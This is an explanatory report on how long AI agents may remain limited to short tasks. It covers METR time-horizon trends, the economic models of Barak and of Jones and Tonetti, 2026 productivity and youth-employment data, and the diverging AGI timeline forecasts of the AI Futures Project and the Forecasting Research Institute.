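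Companies have also set thresholds for themselves. One of Anthropic's is for AI that doubles the pace of progress compared with before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks METR's assessment shows it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A pause that depends on a threshold may come late if a company and its reviewer can disagree about whether it has been crossed.

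Rules about compute would be easier to check. In a November post, Tadepalli favours restricting the compute that companies use for research, on the grounds that it drives much of the acceleration. Another possible target is the efficiency return. On the October paper's baseline, lowering it by about 6% would prevent a self-sustaining explosion, however fast AI took over new tasks. But estimates of efficiency growth differ tenfold, so the 6% figure is not as precise as it looks, and an inspector can count chips much more easily than measure improvements in code.

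Keeping a model private, unlike slowing down, would let the research loop continue, because the loop runs on internal models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies have stronger models than the public can use and far more compute to run them. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If they do, customers could have agents that handle a day's work while the company's own researchers delegate month-long projects. METR's 27-hour figure is for public models, so it would not show that the short-task period had already ended inside the company.

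## How soon would the economy change once AI can do long tasks?

If METR's current trend continues, the best agents will complete half of month-long benchmark tasks by about September 2027. The economy would take longer to change. Developers would first have to turn the ability into a product that customers can depend on, firms would have to adopt it, and their use of it would have to become widespread and well organised enough to show up in national figures for output and jobs. If these steps take ten years or more in total, firms could go on giving short tasks to AI and long ones to people well after AI became able to do both.

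### From a good score to a dependable product

An AI system can be useful for years before anyone can leave it alone with the work. Andre Infante's *When will AI transform the economy* illustrates this with an imaginary firm that translates non-fiction books. A person takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, at $60 an hour. Checking a machine translation takes 100 hours, plus the time to redo any wrong sentences. Each mistake that reaches readers costs the firm $50 in lost business, and the machine itself costs almost nothing. If *e* is the share of sentences that the machine gets wrong, the firm's options cost roughly this much:

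| Method | Cost per book |
|---|---|
| People translate everything | $18,000 |
| The machine translates, people check and correct | $6,000 + $18,000 × *e* |
| The machine translates, nobody checks | $250,000 × *e* |

The machine starts to save money once it gets a little over a third of the sentences right. As it improves, translators spend fewer hours on each book, though the firm may employ just as many of them if lower prices bring in enough new customers. At about 97.4% accuracy, not checking at all becomes the cheapest option, and the human work per book drops from 108 hours to none. If each mistake cost $500, the firm would keep checking until accuracy reached 99.8%.

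Month-long projects probably have a long middle phase too, since a bad decision in the first week can be expensive and hard to spot. Waymo's self-driving cars completed demonstration routes without help in 2010, but the company didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020. In AI research the delay could be much shorter, a little over a year if real work at OpenAI stays a fixed distance behind the benchmarks.

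### From a product to visible results

People can be slow to use AI abilities they already have. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models when GPT-5 was released in August 2025, though they had been available for nearly a year. Use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically.

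Adoption doesn't bring immediate results either. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much, according to an IMF (2025) essay. Firms also had to move workers into factories to use steam, rebuild production lines to use electricity, and change how offices ran to use computers.

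McElheran and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in American manufacturing, where the early effects of AI can be disappointing, especially in older firms. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because productivity dips while a firm pays for changes that haven't yet brought any benefit, then rises.

### From task length to economic growth

Boaz Barak leaves out most of these delays in a calculation from November 2025, so his faster case is close to a lower limit on the time needed. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, he assumes that the share of an industry's tasks that take a person longer than some time *T* is proportional to 1/*T*. Each doubling of the time horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI can't do. (This is Tadepalli's conversion for research tasks, with a tail index of 1.)

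If the horizon doubles every six months, as Barak assumes, AI would go from being able to do half of an industry's tasks to 97% of them in four doublings, or two years. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, this would take 14 months. But if long tasks are as common as the low end of Tadepalli's range implies, it would take nearly four years at Barak's pace.

To get from automated tasks to growth, Barak uses a formula based on the work of the economist Benjamin Jones, for the productivity of research:

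productivity = 1 ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ λ)

Here ρ is the share of tasks that people still do, and λ is how many times more productive AI is than people at the rest. In Barak's faster case, the horizon doubles twice a year, which cuts ρ to a quarter of its value. The cost of running a model of a given ability also falls to about a tenth each year, which raises λ tenfold. After one year, research is 3.1 times as productive as it was when people did everything. Barak considers this close to the threshold for growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

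Barak calls the assumed fall in ρ arguably unrealistic. In his slower case, AI takes over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 75%, and transformative growth still arrives within one to two decades. By his conversion, 9% a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles every seven years. No measurement of office-type work shows growth that slow, so the slower case makes most sense as an allowance for the obstacles that keep firms from using what AI can do.

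Barak also models AI as extra workers. The US labour force is about 160 million, and he assumes that, with capital fixed, output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power of 0.6. Ten million AI workers would then raise output by about 4%, 50 million by 18%, and 160 million by about half. This assumes that an AI worker can do whatever a person can, which isn't true of AI that can only do short tasks.

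### When the remaining tasks hold everything back

If AI can do only some tasks, the others may limit how much the economy can produce. Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model the whole economy using this idea of "weak links".

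Their model depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make output unlimited. When it is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5, the formula for output becomes simple:

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ *Y* across all tasks)

*Y* is how much of each task gets done. Suppose *Y* starts at 1 for every task, so output is also 1. AI then makes half of all tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks, 1 ÷ *Y* falls to zero, while for the others it stays at 1. The average is now 0.5, so output, which is 1 divided by the average, doubles to 2. If the workers from the free tasks then move to the remaining ones, each remaining task has twice as many workers and 1 ÷ *Y* falls to 0.5 there. The average falls to 0.25, and output reaches 4.

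The table shows how much output multiplies for other values of σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

| σ | Workers stay put | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 |

If the remaining tasks are the long ones, many workers will find it hard to move into them. Someone who wrote small functions for the payments app can't immediately lead a change to how the company stores its payments. People usually learn to run such projects by doing years of shorter tasks, which firms would now give to AI. Output would therefore start closer to 2 than to 4. In this simplified economy, people who do the remaining tasks earn four times as much as before, whether or not others join them, while those who can't move earn nothing from work.

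Once everyone who can move to long tasks has done so, growth depends on how quickly people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. So if AI stayed limited to short tasks, the economy would get a large one-time gain followed by slow growth. Most of the possible gain would still be to come, since making half of the remaining tasks free would quadruple output again.

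Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, which they regard as extremes. If machines keep improving as they have across US private business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks can never be automated.

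Their results differ from Barak's largely because AI takes over tasks at such different speeds:

| Case | Remaining tasks automated per year | Time for the remaining tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Barak's faster case | 75% | 6 months |
| Barak's slower case | 9% | 7 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 4% | 17 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 1.7% | 41 years |

Jones and Tonetti's rates rise over time from their starting values, but even Barak's slower case starts at more than twice the rate of their faster one. Jones and Tonetti also measured their rates in an unusual way, by asking ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period.

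There is better evidence that weak links exist. Computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful since 2000, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would presumably spend a growing share of their income on it.

Critics think the model misses what is new about AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that AI "digital workers" could relieve the shortage of human labour, and that inventors would concentrate on the tasks that hold back output. The fourfold pay in the example would certainly attract inventors to those tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes.

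But digital workers only help if they can do the tasks that are in short supply. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person must still decide which matrix to invert, and argues that growth won't accelerate until machines do the vast majority of such tasks. This argument is strong while AI is limited to short tasks. If AI learns to do long office projects as well, the main remaining constraints on growth will be physical work and work that people insist other people do.

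### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow change. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and argues that its effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. Because their argument doesn't depend on a plateau, they found it strange that interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They divide the path from ability to impact into four stages, each with its own speed limit: developers improve the models, companies build products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can be very slow because many parties have to agree. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the harm from not modernising it is obvious. A more capable model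 can't remove such obstacles, which is also why Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would change their conclusion. Prospect reports that trials of AI in hospitals, for example to predict sepsis, have often failed in real use.

One reply is that AI that can do whole jobs requires firms to reorganise less than earlier tools did. A factory owner had to rebuild the production line to benefit from electric motors, and the motors couldn't help with the planning. An agent that can work for a month could learn a firm's procedures as a new employee does, take over an existing role, and help redesign the others.

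Firms have to reorganise more to use AI limited to short tasks, because somebody has to split up the work, supply the background and check each piece. Slow adoption today may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly firms would adopt agents that can do long tasks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that gradual early effects don't make AI continuous with past technologies.

This reply is most convincing for work that people already do remotely, in firms that can hire whomever they like. It is weaker for hospitals, courts and government departments, where the law may require a responsible person and a change may need many people's consent. Getting permission to use even an excellent agent for a job there could take years. New firms built around agents could push older firms to change, but an air traffic control system has no competitors to push it. Some industries could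 therefore leave the short-task economy many years before others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their views about outside barriers would be much harder to defend if AI reached the abilities needed for transformative effects.

### What the 2026 figures show

National productivity figures show no acceleration so far. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Earlier in the year, the bureau put average growth for the current business cycle at 2.2%.

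A single quarter's productivity growth is a poor guide to whether the economy is booming. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6% for the quarter, but growth over the year was 2.1%, so the previous three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6%.

A figure of 2.1% is consistent with either AI staying limited to short tasks or the early part of a transformation, but it is hard to reconcile with an economy that AI has already transformed. Software is about 2% of US output. Barak estimates that automating all of it would raise output by about 2% in total, which would be less than 0.7 percentage points a year if the automation took three years.

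Employment data show a clearer change, but only among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment had fallen about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

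Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. We would expect this pattern from AI that does short tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the checkable, routine work that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive. They don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, it is larger in their data than in national surveys, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT.

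AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than anything in the national statistics. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Revenue rose about 47% from the previous quarter, which was slower than before but still equivalent to more than fourfold growth a year. Some customers clearly adopt new models within months, so not every stage of adoption takes decades. But buying access to a model is easier than reorganising a firm around it. Anthropic's worldwide revenue, at an annual rate of $68 billion, is also only about 0.2% of the size of the US economy, so it can grow very quickly for some time before it has much effect on national output.

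The table gives what each figure would probably do if the short-task economy lasts, and if it is an early phase.

| Figure | Late 2026 | Lasting state | Early phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth | 2.1% a year | Near 2%, perhaps after a temporary rise | Near 2% at first, then rising |
| Employment gap, ages 22 to 25 | 19% (June) | Widens, then levels off | Keeps widening |
| Employment gap, experienced workers | None comparable | Stays small | Opens up |
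| Anthropic's revenue | Twelvefold growth in a year | Levels off once firms have handed over their short tasks | Keeps growing as agents take on longer work |

For several years, productivity figures probably can't distinguish a lasting limit to short tasks from a brief one, and a temporary rise could easily look like the start of a transformation. The employment gap for young workers is not much better as evidence, because AI that never got past short tasks could still close off many more junior jobs. AI companies' revenue would be more useful if they published how much of it came from long tasks. Total revenue could keep growing for years just because more firms were buying help with short ones.

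Employment of experienced workers is the most useful of the four, because they run the long projects. But it could stay high even as AI took over much of their work, if lower costs created enough new demand.

The hours people spend on each finished project, including checking, would be more direct evidence. In Infante's translation firm, those hours fall gradually for a long time and then drop to zero. OpenAI's figures on how often its staff step in are the closest available data, but they come from one AI company, and ordinary employers publish nothing similar.

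## How should a forecast treat the short-horizon period?

Current forecasts of when AI will be able to do long tasks differ by more than twenty years. Anyone predicting wages, planning a business or drafting a law has to decide which forecast to use and whether to rely on a single date.

### Two forecasts, two decades apart

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. AI reaches this level roughly when an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

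The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) when a commercially available AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

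These dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. In that case, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is closer to 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

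### Where the gap comes from

The definitions differ, which can badly distort a comparison. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises a popular forecasting question that requires skill at robotics but not at long projects, so an AI could meet its criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A superhuman AI researcher is also a narrower milestone than the panel's, because it covers one occupation and could exist inside a single company without being for sale.

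But different definitions can't explain the largest disagreement. Lifland and colleagues' white-collar milestone requires AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than the panel asked for. The panel also requires the AI to be on sale, affordable and widely recognised. Those conditions might add years, but they seem unlikely to add decades.

Some of the gap exists because the panel answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which changed Lifland and colleagues' forecast more than anything else did. But the panel also changes its mind slowly. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, about three quarters of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times changed their rating of AI's likely impact in 2040 by at most one point, on a scale that goes up to 10.

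Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. The panel's question did not include that assumption, so the panel's dates should allow for laws and pauses.

The median expert on the panel predicted that the 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and gave even odds that it would reach 8 hours by 2030. These forecasts imply only 1.2 doublings in three or four years, or one every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling every 10 to 20 months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months.

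The experts' prediction already looks too slow. Anthropic's Mythos model reached a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed, and the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November corresponds to about 7 hours at 80% success. At the current pace, the best models will pass 8 hours in early 2027. But some experts may have doubted that METR could measure a horizon that long, because its tasks at the time were too short to do so reliably.

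Even so, benchmark growth explains only a small part of the gap. Superforecasters expected the 8-hour mark two years sooner than the experts did, but the broad milestone only three years sooner. Both groups left about twenty years between AI that reliably does a day of software work and AI that beats strong professionals in every office job. The AI Futures Project thinks that step may take only a year or so, because automated research would speed up everything else. Twenty years makes sense if AI improves much more slowly in some occupations than in software, or if growth stops along the way. The panel's dates therefore depend mostly on AI progress outside software, where there is the least evidence.

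The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on a single estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's assessment, though the project's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance to one that large. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and half of those had a superhuman researcher by February 2027. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were 1.3 instead of 2, in which case the same arithmetic gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several of these also use data from Anthropic.

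### More than one way to anchor a date

The AI Futures Project's model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until August 2026, the model's predictions were based on extrapolating METR's time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) name two large weaknesses of that method. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the horizon's growth will accelerate, and different assumptions about this can change the predicted date enormously.

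An earlier revision shows how much the required horizon depends on judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, the change made his forecast date about six months earlier.

The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the method extrapolates the amount above 1:

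months needed = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months, so uplift would reach the target in May 2028.

The exact target matters much less with this method. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds only three and a half months. By contrast, one forecaster puts the horizon needed to match the best human programmers anywhere from 16 to 4,000 hours, a range that spans 32 months at four months per doubling.

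However, nobody has measured the current uplift well. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported would move it to autumn 2027. The method replaces an uncertain target with an uncertain starting point. This is still an improvement because experiments can measure today's uplift.

Revenue is the other new anchor. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The project guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, then extends the trend to that level. Revenue is easy to measure, but it can also grow without better AI if a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or earns more on each sale.

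Uplift and revenue both come from real work, so they should show whether agents are improving on benchmarks but not in people's jobs. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three anchors, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

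### How long the period lasts under different assumptions

The extrapolation formula converts these disagreements into lengths of time. The table starts from either METR's 27-hour benchmark horizon or a 3-hour horizon for real work, which is slightly above the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's results imply. Starting from 2.2 hours instead of 3 would add two to six months.

The targets are a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) uses the same targets to study whether companies will build software instead of buying it. It estimates that the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023.

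The table uses three doubling times: 3.6 months, which is METR's latest estimate; 7 months, the long-run trend; and 14 months, which might follow if growth in computing power slowed sharply.

| Start | Target | 3.6 months | 7 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (benchmark) | One month | 9.5 months | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 27 hours (benchmark) | One year | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
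| 3 hours (real work) | One month | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 3 hours (real work) | One year | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 10.9 years |

Starting from real work instead of the benchmark adds 3.2 doublings, and aiming for a year instead of a month adds 3.6. Each choice adds about a year at the fastest pace and about four years at the slowest. The doubling time matters most, since going from 3.6 months to 14 adds a little over two years to the top row and eight years to the bottom one.

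The columns are far apart mainly because nobody knows whether future growth will resemble past growth, so better measurement of past growth would reduce the uncertainty only slightly.

All the figures are for 50% success, and requiring 80% would add over two years at the slowest pace. In August 2025, Redwood Research extrapolated a 170-day doubling time and projected that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% success in about four years, or 2029. Based on the November 2026 figures, AI would reach that milestone earlier, in spring 2028.

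### Permanent condition, fixed end or range of dates

The simplest forecast treats the limit to short tasks as permanent. This is reasonable for decisions whose results will come before the limit could plausibly disappear. A company choosing tools for the next six months can assume that its agents will still need someone to divide up long projects. A student starting a three-year degree can't safely assume the same, because agents could be doing month-long projects at work before the student graduates.

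Treating the short-horizon period as a phase with a fixed end is almost as simple as treating it as permanent, and it at least allows for change. But people forget how uncertain the end date is. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their scenario in the year they thought most likely, although their median dates for AI that matches people in all areas were later. They have since added a note to prevent misunderstandings.

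Fixed dates can also become outdated quickly. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces how Kokotajlo's views changed. His numbers imply a median of about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he gave even odds that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. This is a slightly different milestone, but a plan based on his 2018 forecast would have needed rewriting within two years.

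A probability distribution over end dates avoids both problems. It can include some weight on a plateau:

chance that the period is still going after *t* years = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *S*(*t*)

Here *w* is the probability of a plateau, and *S*(*t*) is the chance that the period lasts longer than *t* years if there is no plateau. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when agents will do month-long tasks in real work (the third row of the table), and assigns a weight of 50% to the 3.6-month doubling time, 25% to seven months, 15% to fourteen months, and 10% to a plateau. With these illustrative weights, the period has a 50% chance of lasting more than two years, a 25% chance of lasting more than five, and a 10% chance of lasting more than ten.

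The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish distributions instead of single dates. These are their August 2026 forecasts for an automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

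The early dates are within five months of one another, but the late ones are forty years apart. Even Lifland, who thought an automated coder would more likely than not arrive by early 2030, gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Halstead thought the group's model was overconfident and lowered its probability for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. All three forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecast that allows for pauses should put more weight on late dates.

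### When the average date misleads

An average works badly when a distribution has two humps. Suppose the period will end either soon, at any time from 2028 to 2030 with equal probability, or after a long plateau, at any time from 2050 to 2070. The table shows how the average and median dates depend on the weight given to an early end. (The weights are made up.)

| Weight on an early end | Average date | Median date |
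|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2038 | 2030 |
| 55% | 2043 | 2030 |
| 45% | 2046 | 2051 |

In this example, every average falls in a year when the period has no chance of ending. The median isn't much more reliable. Lowering the weight on an early end from 55% to 45% is a modest change of opinion, but it moves the median 21 years later. If the plateau might last forever, there is no average end date.

Using the average can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a company can spend $3 million on a system that divides projects into pieces agents can do and checks the results. From January 2027, the system saves $1 million a year until agents can do whole projects, for at most ten years. A manager who plans around the average date of 2038 expects ten years of savings and a profit of $7 million. With a 70% chance of an early end, the expected profit is only $1.75 million, and the company has a 47% chance of losing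 money. The investment may still be worthwhile, but a cheaper one-year version might be better because the company could decide again with more evidence.

### What should change the weights

New evidence should change the odds of a plateau according to how much more or less likely that evidence is with a plateau than without one. A 10% probability of a plateau is odds of 1 to 9. If METR reports a result that is five times as likely without a plateau as with one, the odds become 1 to 45, and the probability falls to about 2%. A result five times as likely with a plateau would raise the probability from 10% to about 36%.

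The table gives thresholds for autumn 2027.

| Observation | Latest figure | Favours a short period | Favours a long period |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% benchmark horizon | 27 hours | over 155 hours | under 65 hours |
| OpenAI agents' success without help on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 35% | over 62% | under 49% |
| OpenAI's 80% real-work horizon | about 16 minutes | over 2 hours | under 30 minutes |
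| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | none | at least a quarter | still none |
| Possible improvement that agents gain from experience on Continual Learning Bench | 25% | over 50% | under 30% |
| Share of their team that OpenAI staff would trade for three months of agents | 40% | over 70% | under 50% |

The thresholds in the first two rows are midpoints between the values projected from the three doubling times. For example, METR's horizon would reach about 270 hours at the fastest pace, 90 at the middle one and 50 at the slowest. The thresholds in the other rows are rougher judgments.

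OpenAI's success rates should count for more than METR's benchmark. Continued growth on the benchmark would be strong evidence against a plateau in ability, but Naam could accept it and still argue that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmark. If the benchmark horizon passes 155 hours while OpenAI's agents still fail at most four-to-eight-hour tasks, the forecaster should put more weight on that gap growing.

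The last row comes from a survey of 101 people, reported by The Rundown AI. The survey question is almost directly about the superhuman researcher milestone, which a company has reached when it would give up its whole human research team to keep its AI. But the trade was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if their colleagues could really lose their jobs.

The amount people use AI is a poorer guide to when the short-horizon period will end. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, about four times the August figure, but people could use agents that heavily for short tasks alone. Anthropic's measure is somewhat better. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises.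 If the share passed 75% during 2027, that would support an early end to the period, though Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this measure.

Some useful tests come sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that by early 2027, AI would succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled research engineer at an AI company, new to the task, a full working day. A curve fitted to OpenAI's October results gives the company's agents about a 30% chance of success on eight-hour tasks. They would reach 50% around May 2027 if their horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and around the end of July if it doubled every five. Reaching 50% by March would require faster growth than either trend.

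If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, forecasters should give much less weight to the AI Futures Project's fast scenario. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a less reliable test because the company will judge its own success, as it did with its "research intern" goal.

A pause in AI training would not test these forecasts. If governments blocked training for two years, the horizon might stop growing even though long tasks had not proved harder than expected. A forecaster should then expect the short-horizon period to end later, without becoming more confident that AI can't learn to do long projects.

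Forecasts about the economy need a separate estimate of how long adoption will take, based on its own evidence. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents reported that their organisation had skipped buying at least one piece of software because it could build the functions with coding agents. But purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. If that share fell below its 2022 level, it would suggest that firms were changing how they get software and not just experimenting. Even then, much of the change might not show up in the official figures, because statisticians value the software that firms build for themselves by what those firms pay their developers.
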